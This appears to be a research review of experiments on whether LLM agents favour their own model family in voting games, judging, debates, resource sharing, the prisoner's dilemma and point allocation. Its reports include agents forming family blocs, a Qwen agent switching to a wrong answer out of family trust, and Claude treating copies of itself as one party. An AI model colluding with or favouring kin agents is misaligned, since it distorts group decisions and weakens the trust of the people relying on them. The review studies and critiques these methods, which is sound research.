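If agents split because they recognised style, there would be a split in the first row, but there is almost none. Associations with family names would not cause a split by colour, yet in Exclusion the colours divided teams even more sharply than the names did. That leaves the shared label as the main cause.

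The family label may not be the only cause of the split. In Leader Election, scores were higher with true names than with shuffled names in all six types of team, and the gap in the table (0.53 against 0.35) is about three times its standard error. Sharing a model as well as a label seems to strengthen the split in that game. Exclusion shows no consistent pattern of this kind.

The effect persisted when the researchers removed Gemma, so it does not depend on that family alone. It also persisted when all the models used the same sampling settings, which control how randomly a model picks its words.

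### A flaw in shuffling small teams

In two experiments, Leader Election and Exclusion, the clusters under shuffled names matched the true families well enough to pass all four tests, with scores of 0.18 and 0.29 respectively. Both experiments used teams of nine agents split 4/3/2. Del Giudice and colleagues attribute the match to the shuffle itself rather than to agents recognising models from their own family.

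Call the families A, B and C, with four, three and two members. The shuffle keeps four A labels, three B labels and two C labels, and no agent may keep its own. The four A agents must therefore take their labels from the three Bs and two Cs, which leaves two possibilities:

- They take two Bs and two Cs. No C labels remain, so all three B agents must carry the label A.
- They take three Bs and one C. No B labels remain, so both C agents must carry the label A.

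Either way, one whole family shares a false label. A team that splits exactly by visible label will keep that family together, so its clusters will partly match the true families even if no agent recognises another's true family.

Teams split 3/3/3 have a milder version of the problem. Each agent has only two false labels available, so at least two of the three members of every family must share a false label. In the usual case, where each family divides two to one, the false grouping has an AMI of about 0.17 with the true families before the game begins, which is enough to explain the 0.10 and 0.13 in the table. When the researchers used colours, they required every family to include at least two, and the match with true families fell to zero or below in equal teams.

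An experimenter can avoid the problem by using more families, or by checking how much the two groupings overlap before running any games.

### Style is present, but votes follow the label

The unlabelled result is informative only if the messages still carried some trace of their author's family. To check this, Del Giudice and colleagues measured the probability that one agent's model assigns to another agent's message, a version of the text-familiarity measure used for judges. Messages from the same family were slightly more probable, by up to 0.07 log units per character. This gap appeared with and without labels, and when names were shuffled it followed the true family. The messages therefore contained a stylistic cue to family, but teams did not split according to it.

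A second probe measured the probability each agent's model assigned to a peer's vote, given everything the agent had read. The gap between same-group and other-group peers was very small without labels and larger with them. When names were shuffled, the gap followed the announced label.

This average combines models that behaved differently. In Leader Election with 12 agents in equal families, true names raised the gap for GPT-OSS from 0.10 to 0.23. In Exclusion, the same model's gap with true names was −0.07, meaning it gave its own family's votes slightly less probability than other votes.

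The agents also had little basis for rejecting a false label. When asked which family they belonged to, models that had been given no label answered correctly 35% of the time. (Gemma answered "Gemini", which counted as wrong.) Models given a false label repeated it in 78% of answers and named their true family in 11%.

### Favouritism or a way to coordinate

Agents can split along labels without preferring their own kind. A team that must gather 75% of its votes behind one candidate needs some way to form a bloc, and grouping by a visible label is an obvious one.

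The messages suggest that agents used labels in this way. No message named a family when there were no labels, but when labels showed true names, about 60% of messages in Leader Election and between 32% and 39% in Exclusion named one. A Qwen model labeled GPT wrote that "supporting a Qwen representative weakens our collective influence", which is openly partisan but also a plan for winning a vote.

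The rules may encourage such plans. In Exclusion with equal families, the target number of survivors equals the size of one family, so a team can win by removing every other family. In Leader Election, agents also read in the prompt that the leader will be the group's only channel to humans and will relay their orders. An agent could take these rules as reasons to want a member of its family in charge or among the survivors, even though Del Giudice and colleagues describe the games as having no stakes because no agent gains points from its family's success.

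Giving every peer a colour and leaving the actor without one could separate the two accounts. If the actor still organised its votes by colour, it would be using the labels to coordinate, because it would have no group of its own to favour.

### What the labels cost

The next table compares teams without labels and teams with true family names. Failed games count as lasting the full number of rounds.

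| Task | Agents | Success rate | Rounds | Tokens (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader Election | 9 | 100% → 96% | 6.9 → 9.8 | 91 → 161 |
| Leader Election | 12 | 99% → 86% | 7.2 → 10.5 | 114 → 208 |
| Leader Election | 25 | 99% → 84% | 7.9 → 10.9 | 216 → 403 |
| Exclusion | 9 | 100% → 89% | 12.0 → 13.9 | 166 → 227 |
| Exclusion | 12 | 82.5% → 50% | 17.3 → 18.8 | 219 → 295 |
| Exclusion | 25 | 8% → 0% | 29.9 → 30.0 | 623 → 711 |
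| GPQA-Diamond | 9 | 82% → 75% | 8.4 → 11.0 | 316 → 346 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 12 | 72% → 64% | 12.6 → 14.5 | 395 → 430 |

Del Giudice and colleagues report that, across the two games, labelled teams took 30% more rounds and used 55% more tokens than unlabelled teams, and their success rate was 81% rather than 96%. The success rates leave out Exclusion with 25 agents, which almost no team could finish even without labels. In the other settings, labelled teams used 1.5 to 2.2 times as many tokens per success.

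These figures show that labels make the agents less efficient, but not that the split causes all of the loss. Labels also give each agent more to think about, and that alone could lengthen its reasoning. If the split were the cause, a weaker split should reduce efficiency less. With nine agents, shuffled names produced a weaker split than true names in both Leader Election and GPQA-Diamond, but the game was shorter only in Leader Election (8.3 rounds against 9.8). On GPQA-Diamond it was slightly longer (11.5 rounds against 11.0).

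GPQA-Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Teams played Leader Election while discussing a question, and the elected leader's answer became the team's answer. The AMI for equal families was 0.02 without labels and between 0.35 and 0.40 with true labels, so the split also appears when the question has a right answer. The lower success rate counts both electing an agent with the wrong answer and electing nobody as failures.

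One published game shows how a family label can lead a team to a wrong answer. A Qwen agent had the correct option, B, but decided to vote for another Qwen agent that had answered C, reasoning that "Qwen models are usually reliable". It wrote to two Qwen agents, both replied with C, and it switched to C. The agent it had backed then won the team's vote, and the team gave the wrong answer.

### Preference without any label

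In other settings, models do respond to authorship even when it isn't labeled. In *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025), models chose between two descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and one by a language model. The items were 109 products, 100 academic papers and 250 films. Five models both wrote descriptions and chose between them, and they saw each pair in both orders.

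The model-written text might simply have been better, so the researchers also asked people to choose without knowing who had written what. The table shows how often each group picked the item that GPT-4 had described.

| Item | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

The human figures come from 13 research assistants, six for each type of item, so the smaller gaps are uncertain. The gap for products is too large to dismiss because of the small sample. Models and people chose GPT-3.5's film summaries about equally often (56% and 57%).

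This preference could be in-group bias with all language models as the group, or a taste that the models share. It is evidence of kinship bias only if models also favour text from their own family. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) tested for this using the grid of pairings formed by having the same five models write and choose. After removing the main effects of writer and chooser, it found that models chose their own text 1.9 percentage points more often than expected (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). The design had a 97% chance of detecting an effect of five points, so a large preference for their own text is unlikely here, though a small one remains possible.

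The grid contains only one pair of models from the same developer, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They chose each other's text slightly less often than expected, but one pair is too little evidence to draw conclusions about model families. Żatuchin declares a commercial interest, as he runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands.

The same calculation gives a much larger figure, 14.8 points, for an experiment that Tan and colleagues published in 2024. In that experiment, models answered questions using two passages, one retrieved from a document collection and one written by a model. Żatuchin points out that a passage a model wrote repeats what that model already believes. The model may therefore prefer the passage only because it agrees with the content, regardless of style or authorship. The same problem affects any test in which models from the same family share beliefs as well as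 writing habits.

These results fit with the lack of a split in unlabelled teams. If all models share a taste, it gives a Qwen agent no reason to prefer Qwen over Gemma. Awuni and colleagues found a family preference in judges that compared full answers on their merits. Agents in the voting games exchanged short messages about whom to elect or remove, so style had less chance to matter.

### Hiding identities in judging and debate

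Researchers who study judges and debates often compare only two conditions, identity visible and identity hidden. The result depends heavily on which identity they hide.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* tests the simplest cue, a label that attributes a piece of work to the judge itself or to another model. All ten judges gave higher scores under the self-label than under the other-label. Compared with their blind scores for the same work, six judges both raised their scores for "self" and lowered them for "other". Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised their scores for "self", and GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores for "other".

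In debates, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, found a bias in the opposite direction. Five copies of one model answered a question, and each then saw its own answer and one peer's before answering again. The researchers looked at cases where the two answers differed. They measured how often the agent switched to the peer's answer (conformity) and how often it kept its own (obstinacy). Their model of the debate gives

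conformity − obstinacy = [(b_peer − b_own) + (w_peer − w_own)] / T

Here b_peer and b_own are the strengths of the agent's existing belief in each answer, w_peer and w_own are the weights it gives to each source, and T is its total belief across all answers after the update. Hiding who wrote which answer should make the two weights equal. Subtracting the hidden result from the visible one then leaves (w_peer − w_own) / T, which the researchers call the identity bias coefficient.

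The coefficient was positive in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, so agents usually gave a peer's answer more weight than their own. The largest value came from Qwen-32B on medical questions. It adopted the peer's answer 80% of the time and kept its own 19% of the time when sources were visible, compared with 51% and 49% when sources were hidden.

The coefficient may include an effect of answer order. The visible prompt always placed the agent's own answer before the peer's, whereas the hidden version put them in random order. A model that tends to follow whatever it read last would therefore conform less in the hidden version.

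Second, the measurements are noisy. Copies of one model with the same prompt are interchangeable, so the gap between conformity and obstinacy should average zero when sources are hidden, but the observed gaps ranged from −0.157 to +0.111. Nine of the 20 coefficients are smaller in magnitude than the largest of these errors, 0.157, though the 0.584 for Qwen-32B is far larger.

Choi and colleagues hid who wrote each answer but not the writer's family, and every agent in a debate ran on the same model. Their results therefore provide no evidence about kinship bias. They do show that favouring one's own group is separate from favouring oneself, because an agent can side with its family and still defer to another member's answer over its own earlier one.

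In *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation*, Dietrich (2026) had three agents score political statements and let them revise their scores after seeing the others' reasoning. Model names could appear in two places, with the peers' scores and with a report from a fact-checking model. Dietrich measured how far agents moved towards their peers when names were visible and when they were hidden.

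Hiding names on the peer route alone barely changed movement towards peers (between −0.018 and +0.003). Hiding them on both routes reduced it by 0.030 to 0.087 in the three teams built on a single model and increased it by 0.031 in the mixed team. Dietrich concludes that the two routes have opposite effects, which cancel out when only one is hidden. But the fact-checker's name is visible in both conditions of the first comparison, so it can't offset the effect of hiding peer names. The simpler reading is that names on the peer route made no measurable difference.

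None of the differences was statistically significant. Dietrich ran the fully visible condition twice for each team, and the results differed by up to 0.062 even though the settings were identical. Only the 0.087 difference for the team of GPT models is larger than that.

### Anonymity as a remedy

Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding model families from the agents but having the software that runs the team record them for routing, auditing and accountability. Their results support this for teams that need to reach agreement, since teams without family labels were faster, cheaper and more often successful.

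The benefit of anonymity for accuracy is less clear in debates. When Qwen-32B agents debated medical questions anonymously, they abandoned a correct answer for a peer's wrong one 64% less often, but they also corrected their own mistakes 15% less often. The accuracy of the final majority vote barely changed across the models and tasks that Choi and colleagues tested. They argue that this is expected, because hiding who gave each answer removes a distortion without adding evidence about which answer is right.

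Anonymity can also remove useful information. If one agent is better at medicine, its peers should give its medical answers more weight. Choi and colleagues tried to test this by presenting one agent as a doctor, and found that anonymity reduced agreement by a third for both the doctor and a generic assistant. But the "doctor" was no more accurate than the assistant (both got about 80% right), so its peers lost nothing by ignoring it. A proper test would need agents that differ in skill. Del Giudice and colleagues suggest a compromise in which agents see descriptions of one another's relevant capabilities but not their families.

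A family name also helps an agent judge how independent other agents' answers are. Two copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between models from different developers. An agent that can't see family names will count both kinds of agreement equally. The software that collects the votes could correct for this if it makes the final decision, but it can't do so while the agents are still persuading one another.

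Removing names from a prompt does not make agents fully anonymous either. Their style remains, and names can leak through another part of the system, as with Dietrich's fact-checker. The unlabelled agents in the voting games kept fixed identifiers, so a peer could still remember that agent_3 had been helpful. Changing those identifiers (an alias control) would hide individuals along with families, but agents would lose track of which peers had earned their trust.

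## Measuring favour in help and cooperation

Experiments on help and cooperation record what an agent gives away and to whom. An agent that lends computing time or money to a partner has less left for its own task, whereas it gives up nothing by voting for a member of its own family or grading that member's answer generously.

Cassel and colleagues built seven settings in which one model, the actor, could help another, and a label told the actor which model that was. They paired five models in a grid, with each model serving in both roles: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, xAI's Grok 4.3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. They were interested in whether models consider one another's welfare for its own sake, but they measured only behaviour, since an agent can help for other reasons.

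Averaged over the settings, an actor's rate of helping its own family differed from its rate of helping other families by up to 13 percentage points. Claude and Gemini treated their own family better, and Grok treated its own worse.

### Sharing a queue and supporting a peer

In the queue-sharing task, two agents use a computing cluster that closes at a fixed time. The actor has already submitted six jobs of about 18 minutes each, which almost exactly fill the time left. The partner has six jobs of about three minutes each, queued behind the actor's, and won't finish any of them unless the actor gives up a slot. The instructions don't mention sharing or competing.

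The outcome is the share of an actor's six jobs that it loses by making room, according to the scheduler's records. A yes-or-no measure would have counted actors that made room but lost nothing, such as one that released two jobs and still completed all six. On average, actors lost between 16.4% (Gemini) and 33.9% (Grok) of their jobs.

In the distressed-peer task, two agents, an actor and a partner, do separate work and share a forum. The partner is failing at a very hard proof and is prompted to be candid about how the work is going. The actor has a coding task and a deadline, and learns about the partner only if it reads the forum. The researchers counted the runs in which the actor comforted or praised the partner, and separately those in which it offered to work on the proof. Two judge models from different developers read the messages with all model names masked, and a message counted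 only if both gave it the same label.

Such a task can reveal a bias only if actors help in some decisions and not in others. In a version with scripted messages, Claude replied to the peer in 0.7% of decisions when the message expressed moderate frustration and in 94.7% when it expressed strong frustration. Both rates leave almost no room for the peer's family to affect how often Claude replies.

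### How much of the favour is particular to the pair

The headline result comes from row contrasts, so it includes any favour that all the actors show a partner.

Cassel and colleagues publish a five-by-five table for each task outside their research settings, so the partner's general treatment can be subtracted. Actors also differ in overall generosity, so the calculation has to remove both main effects. With five families,

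row contrast = 5/4 × [b(f) + g(f, f)]

where b(f) is the partner main effect and g(f, f) is the own-family interaction.

In one task, the actor manages a subagent, and a code-review program insults that subagent. Gemini comforted Gemini subagents in 85% of runs and other subagents in 35%, a row contrast of 50 points. On average, the five actors comforted Gemini subagents in 55% of runs and all subagents in 33%, so b is 22. Gemini comforted all subagents in 45% of runs on average, so g is 85 − 45 − 55 + 33 = 18. Of the 50 points, 5/4 × 22 = 27.5 reflect how actors in general treat Gemini subagents, and 5/4 × 18 = 22.5 are specific to how Gemini treats them.

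The table applies this correction to every task with a published grid. In the capacity and budget tasks, the actor holds a resource that would complete more items on the partner's list than on the actor's own list. In the abuse task, the actor monitors a conversation in which one agent insults another, and intervening means leaving other conversations unreviewed. All figures are in percentage points.

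| Outcome | Claude, row contrast | Claude, corrected | Gemini, row contrast | Gemini, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up queued jobs | 4.8 | 3.0 | −4.2 | −11.2 |
| Sharing test capacity | 48.8 | 33.3 | 5.0 | −0.5 |
| Sharing a budget | 23.8 | 17.4 | 8.8 | 6.1 |
| Comforting a subagent | 1.3 | 8.8 | 50.0 | 22.5 |
| Intervening against abuse | 21.7 | 16.3 | −0.4 | −1.6 |
| Supporting a distressed peer | 0.0 | −5.8 | 16.3 | −2.0 |
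| Offering a distressed peer help | 2.5 | 5.5 | 38.8 | 33.0 |

Claude's favour in the capacity and budget tasks shrinks but remains, as does Gemini's in offers of help. Gemini's extra comfort for its own subagents falls by more than half, and its extra support for distressed Gemini peers disappears. Most cells have 20 runs, so the standard error of a corrected figure can reach 11 points for a yes-or-no outcome. Most of the smaller entries are therefore indistinguishable from zero.

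Claude's 16.3 points in the abuse task are probably due to chance, because the row contrast fell from 21.7 points to 2.7 when the researchers repeated the row with twice as many runs per label. Gemini's −2.0 for supporting a peer depends on the strict coding rule. If one judge's code is enough, Gemini's support for Gemini peers rises from 35% to 70% of runs, and the gap between own-model and other pairs in the whole grid grows from 4.5 points to about 11.

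Cassel and colleagues control for general treatment only when they test a whole grid at once. Their test compares matchings, in which every model appears once as an actor and once as a partner. Five models allow 120 matchings, including the diagonal, where each model is paired with itself. The main effects of actor and partner contribute equally to all 120, so an unusually high diagonal suggests that models favour their own kind.

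The diagonal was unusually high in only one of seven grids, where actors offered help to a distressed peer in 20.0% of own-model runs and 6.8% of the others (p = 0.017, or 0.12 after a correction for seven tests). In the queue, actors gave up less for their own model than for other models, 16.3% of their jobs compared with 23.3% (p = 0.10). These results show little sign that models generally favour their own kind. Claude or Gemini alone could still do so, because models that do the opposite would offset the effect in the average.

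Grok's apparent bias against other Grok agents is harder to interpret. As an actor in the queue, it gave up 41.4% of its jobs for other models and 3.7% for another Grok. But Grok partners asked for resources in only 23% of runs, while other partners asked in 86% to 100%, and partners rarely receive resources they don't ask for. Two Grok agents may fail to share because neither brings up sharing.

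The correction can also create a false bias when an actor's support rate is at the bottom of the scale. Grok never supported any distressed peer, yet its corrected own-family figure is 16.8 points. Other actors supported Grok less than they supported most partners, so the formula predicts a negative rate for Grok supporting Grok, and the actual rate of zero is higher than that prediction. Grok mostly ignored the forum discussion and posted idle status messages in a loop.

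### What Claude responds to in the budget task

The partners in the grid were live models, so Claude might have favoured Claude partners because they made better requests. Cassel and colleagues tested this in the budget task by changing the partner name that Claude saw, a method similar to shuffling the labels in the voting games.

The actor runs one of two purchasing desks and holds the whole budget of $12,382, which is just enough for its own list. The partner has no money and needs $1,987. If the actor sends that amount, the partner can buy all eight items on its list, but the actor has to drop at least one of its six. Claude was always the actor, and each cell had 80 sessions.

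| Partner's real model | Name shown: Claude | Name shown: GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 58.8% gave | 15.0% gave |
| GPT | 51.3% gave | 26.3% gave |

Claude gave in 55.0% of sessions when it saw its own name and in 20.6% when it saw GPT's. The actual model behind the name made no significant difference (36.9% for Claude and 38.8% for GPT).

It is unclear whether Claude responds to sharing a name with its partner or to the reputations of the two names. In the original grid, Grok gave to Claude in 30% of sessions and to GPT in none, the same 30-point gap that Claude showed (45% and 15%). Grok isn't in Claude's family, so its preference must have another cause, perhaps Claude's name or the way Claude asked. Repeating the name swap with Grok or Gemini as the actor would show how much of Claude's gap also appears in other families.

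Claude's stated reasons are also ambiguous. The researchers reran the Claude–Claude pairing and obtained summaries of the actor's reasoning. In 10 of 40 sessions, the actor wrote that its partner's identity had affected its choice, always in favour of giving. It gave as its reason either that two copies of one model are not really competing or that it could trust a copy's proposal. Either reason could lead it to treat a copy differently without any preference for its own kind.

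### Cooperating with a near-copy

The prisoner's dilemma shows why a self-interested agent might cooperate with a copy of itself. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The table gives the actor's points in the version used in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026).

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
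| Actor cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Actor defects | 3 | 1 |

The actor gets one more point by defecting, whatever the partner does. But if both players defect, they get 1 point each, when they would have had 2 each if both had cooperated.

The usual argument for defecting assumes that the two choices are independent. Suppose instead that the partner makes the same choice as the actor with probability s, and otherwise cooperates with some fixed probability p. The actor's expected points are

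- if it cooperates: 2s + 2p(1 − s)
- if it defects: s + (1 + 2p)(1 − s)

The difference is 2s − 1, so cooperating earns more points when s is above 0.5, whatever p is. An actor that cares only about its own points should then cooperate with a close copy and defect against a stranger whose choices are unrelated to its own, which looks the same as favouritism from the outside.

Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. It is sound under evidential decision theory, because the actor's own choice is evidence of what its copy will choose. Under causal decision theory, only a choice's effects matter, and neither player can influence the other's move, so the actor should defect even against a perfect copy.

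Kundu and colleagues tested how nine models respond to this kind of similarity. They instructed each agent to maximise its own points and told it that its partner's decision-making was X% similar to its own, with X running from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. The game had one round, and the researchers took ten samples at each value of X.

Six models (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B) always defected at a score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%. They reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, while the older GPT-4o mixed cooperation and defection throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at a score of 80%, in 70% of samples, and never cooperated at higher scores.

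The written reasoning helps explain these differences. GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning was that a partner that reasons identically will also conclude that defecting is better, so both will defect. The same argument sometimes appeared in Haiku's reasoning at 100%. In one sample at 80%, Haiku's reasoning was based on the assumption that a partner that didn't match its choice would do the opposite, which gives 1.6 expected points for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting. On that assumption, cooperating has the higher expected score only above 75%.

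Two controls removed the score. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When the prompt said that a similarity score existed but was unavailable, Gemini, Grok and Qwen still cooperated in some samples. Mentioning similarity was therefore enough to affect these three models. They may have treated the missing score as high, or the word "similarity" itself may have prompted them to cooperate.

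### Telling correlated choice from favouritism

Changing the payoffs may help show whether agents are calculating. Kundu and colleagues raised the benefit that a cooperator gives its partner, which lowers the threshold in the formula from 50% to 20% in one version and 10% in another. As expected, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma began to cooperate almost always at scores between 10% and 30%. Multiplying all payoffs by 3 or 10 leaves the threshold at 50%, and behaviour barely changed.

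But an agent that cares about similar partners would do the same. Suppose it values each of its partner's points at a fraction w of one of its own. In the original game, an agent that cooperates loses 1 point and gives its partner 2, so it cooperates when 2w is greater than 1, or w is above 0.5. In the two modified games, the partner gains 5 or 10 points, and the thresholds for w are 0.2 and 0.1. These are the same as the thresholds for s. If concern for the partner rises in step with the similarity score, changing the payoffs in this way cannot distinguish that concern from correlated choice.

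The agents' written reasoning supports the strategic account. When a judging model searched the text for 17 kinds of justification, maximising one's own payoff was important in every model's reasoning, and concern for the players' joint welfare was mostly absent. The argument that similar players will reach the same decision became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of samples. But the prompt told agents to pursue their own points, which made this kind of reasoning more likely, and written reasoning doesn't always reveal what caused a choice.

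Other results are harder to explain as sound strategy. When the prompt described the score as a comparison of random coin tosses or die rolls, Gemini and Claude still cooperated more at higher scores, although such a score doesn't predict a partner's choice. When the prompt gave the same information as a percentage of difference, Gemma cooperated only at 0% different and Claude stopped cooperating altogether. For some models, the word "similar" seems to have some of the same effect as a group label.

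A cleaner test would separate the two explanations. Some agents would read that their partner comes from their own family but reasons differently, and others that it comes from another family but will reach the same conclusion. The first group would cooperate more if favouritism drives cooperation, and the second would if correlated choice does. Kundu and colleagues cite a 2026 workshop paper by Za, Panos and Cuheln that compared the two factors and found that cooperation followed expected shared reasoning rather than shared model identity.

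A simpler test would be to tell the actor what its partner has already chosen. The actor's decision is then no longer evidence about the partner's, so a purely self-interested actor should defect, while one that favours its own family still has a reason to cooperate.

The capacity task comes close to this second test. The partner has nothing to give back and makes no matching choice, so Claude has no reason to share under the formula for the prisoner's dilemma. Simple correlated choice therefore can't explain why Claude shared with Claude partners in 75% of sessions and with others in 26%. In a rerun of 40 sessions, the rate for Claude partners was 67.5%.

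Claude may instead treat two copies of itself as a single party. In one session of the rerun it reasoned that "both parties are effectively me", and it sometimes assumed that the two agents shared an objective. An agent that thinks this way should favour an exact copy more than a different model from the same family. The capacity grid can't test this, because it includes only one model from each family.

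Cassel and colleagues used a sibling model in their research settings, where the actor designs experiments that might harm a model's welfare. Claude Opus 4.8 showed modestly more concern for Claude Sonnet 4.6 than for models from other developers, and no other actor favoured its own family in these settings. This suggests that Claude's favour extends beyond exact copies of itself, although the comparison is again a row contrast.

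### Differences between actors that look like differences between pairs

Models differ so much in how often they cooperate that an unbalanced comparison can easily produce an apparent family effect. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games. In the cooperation games, the share of cooperative choices ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The prompt referred only to "another player", so the models were not responding to family names.

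Suppose Opus and Nano cooperate at these rates with everyone. Pairs of Opus agents then cooperate 71.5% of the time, mixed pairs 36.5% and pairs of Nano agents 1.5%. Comparing Opus pairs with mixed pairs would show a gap of 35 points, which might be mistaken for evidence that Claude agents cooperate best among themselves. In the grid the gap disappears, because each actor's row shows the same rate for every partner.

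Reciprocity can look like kinship bias even in a full grid. In the tournament, Opus cooperated in 92.8% of rounds after its opponent had cooperated and in 4.5% after its opponent had defected. For Nano, the rates were 2.1% and 1.0%. The next table roughly estimates the size of the effect by applying these rates to ten rounds of play. It assumes first-round cooperation rates of 100% for Opus and 2% for Nano, because Opus almost always cooperated in the first round and Nano hardly ever did.

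| Actor | Partner | Cooperation in round 1 | Average over ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | Opus | 100% | 76% |
| Opus | Nano | 100% | 15% |
| Nano | Opus | 2% | 1% |
| Nano | Nano | 2% | 1% |

The agents in this calculation respond only to their opponent's last move. Over ten rounds, the own-family cells minus the mixed cells still come to 76 + 1 − 15 − 1 = 61 points, which looks like a very strong kinship bias, but the same sum is zero in round 1.

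The tournament can't provide the missing pairings for its most cooperative models. Sixteen models played one another and themselves, while the nine frontier models, including Opus, met only fixed strategies such as "always defect" or "copy the opponent's last move". The overall rates of the two groups therefore come from play against different partners. The difference in partners hardly matters for Nano, which defected whatever its opponent did, but it matters for models that reciprocate. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's more capable models are more cooperative, because the Haiku models cooperated 39% to 40% of the time and the Sonnet and Opus models 69% to 72%. The Haiku models played other language models, many of which defected, so some of that gap may come from their partners.

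Cooperation also varies widely within a model family. Among OpenAI's models, the rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. If a study tests only one model per family, the choice of versions could determine which developer's agents appear more cooperative.

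## Dividing points: cost, shared history and reputation

Agents may be generous to a named model simply because of its reputation, which an arbitrary group label, such as a colour, doesn't have. Voting teams still split by colour, but those agents could have been using the colours to coordinate. In a simpler task that removes both explanations, the actor divides points between two other agents, one from each group, and the agents don't have to reach any agreement.

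Tajfel and colleagues gave schoolboys much the same task. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) describes versions in which the actor must choose among fixed pairs of payoffs, but in the experiments below the actor can divide the points freely. Most models divide the points when asked, although gpt-oss-120B refused up to 24% of allocations in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026).

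In the usual agent version, as in Tajfel's, the actor keeps none of the points. This rules out self-interest, but it also means the actor gives up nothing by favouring its own group. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) tested how much that matters, using fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models in about 4,400 small simulated societies.

### Label effect and history effect

A typical society has eight agents in two groups of four. The groups have names such as Blue and Gold, which Chen reshuffled for every society, and the agents know one another only as A1 to A8. In each of ten rounds, every agent divides ten points between two peers, one from each group. Each agent's history is a log of what it gave, what it received, from whom, and which group everyone belongs to. After ten rounds, the log has about 30 entries.

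The agent then makes a series of decisions, each in a separate call with no memory of the others. Each condition is matched with another that differs in one respect, such as whether the agent sees its log or whether the candidates carry group labels.

Chen used two versions of the decision. In the *costless* version, the agent divides ten points between two candidates and is told in the prompt that it receives nothing either way. In the *costly* version, it can also keep points for itself, so each point it gives away leaves it with one fewer.

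Favouritism, F, is the number of points that go to the in-group candidate minus the number that go to the out-group candidate. A 7–3 split in favour of the in-group gives F = 4. Three conditions are enough to define the two main measures:

- label effect = F(label, no history) − F(no label, no history)
- history effect = F(label and history) − F(label, no history)

An agent with neither a label nor a history cannot tell which candidate is in its group, so its F should be close to zero. The label is visible in both conditions of the second subtraction, so the difference is only what the log adds.

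### What happens when giving has a cost

With GPT-4.1 mini in the costless version, the label effect was 6.23 points (95% interval 5.27 to 7.19), roughly an 8–2 split. The history effect was 0.42, and its interval included zero. Alone, these results would suggest that the label accounts for nearly all of the effect and that ten rounds of interaction hardly matter.

In the costly version, the label effect fell to 1.84 (1.41 to 2.27) and the history effect rose to 3.77 (2.95 to 4.59), so history now had the larger effect.

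The two effects add up to the total favouritism of an agent with both a label and a history, relative to an agent with neither. For GPT-4.1 mini, this total was 6.65 in the costless version and 5.61 in the costly one, a drop of only 1.04. So the cost made little difference to agents with a history. It mainly reduced the favouritism of agents with only a label. The history effect is measured relative to those agents, so it grew as their favouritism shrank.

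The table gives both effects and their sum for ten of the 18 models.

| Model | Costless: label | History | Sum | Costly: label | History | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.55 | −1.26 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 0.42 | 6.65 | 1.84 | 3.77 | 5.61 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.86 | 1.22 | 6.08 | 1.55 | 4.76 | 6.31 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.24 | 0.76 | 10.00 | 4.36 | 5.57 | 9.93 |
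| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 0.43 | 10.00 | 2.25 | 7.75 | 10.00 |
| o3 | 4.46 | 5.29 | 9.75 | 1.27 | 7.21 | 8.48 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 1.91 | 5.53 | 2.73 | 4.45 | 7.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.07 | −0.01 |

When giving was costless, 12 of the 15 OpenAI models had a label effect above 3 points. The effect fell in all 12 when giving had a cost, and their median went from 6.6 points to 2.1. The history effect when giving had a cost was positive in 13 of the 15 models and at least about 3.5 points in 11.

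Chen also changed the costless prompt one phrase at a time. With the original wording, between 54% and 58% of answers gave all ten points to one candidate. Deleting the sentence about receiving nothing reduced this to 25%, and adding the option to keep points reduced it to zero. Part of the label effect therefore comes from a sentence that doesn't change the payoffs. A model may treat that sentence as a cue that the experiment is about groups, since the decision involves nothing else.

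### The ceiling in the costless version

F can't exceed 10. In the costless version, GPT-5.6 Terra reached 9.57 from the label alone, so its history could add at most 0.43, and it added exactly that. Chen calls this a ceiling effect. For six of the fifteen OpenAI models, the label and history effects in the costless version add up to 10, within 0.02, so those agents gave everything to the in-group once they had a history. For these models, a history effect near zero doesn't show whether history matters.

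The results for o3 support this explanation. Its label effect was smaller, which left more room for shared history to have an effect, and its history effect was 5.29 even when giving was free.

Chen extends the explanation to all the small history effects in the costless version, but it doesn't fit GPT-4.1 mini. That model's total was 6.65, which left more than three points of room, so the 0.42 means that history really did add almost nothing. The label and the history may push this model towards the same split, with either one enough to get it most of the way there.

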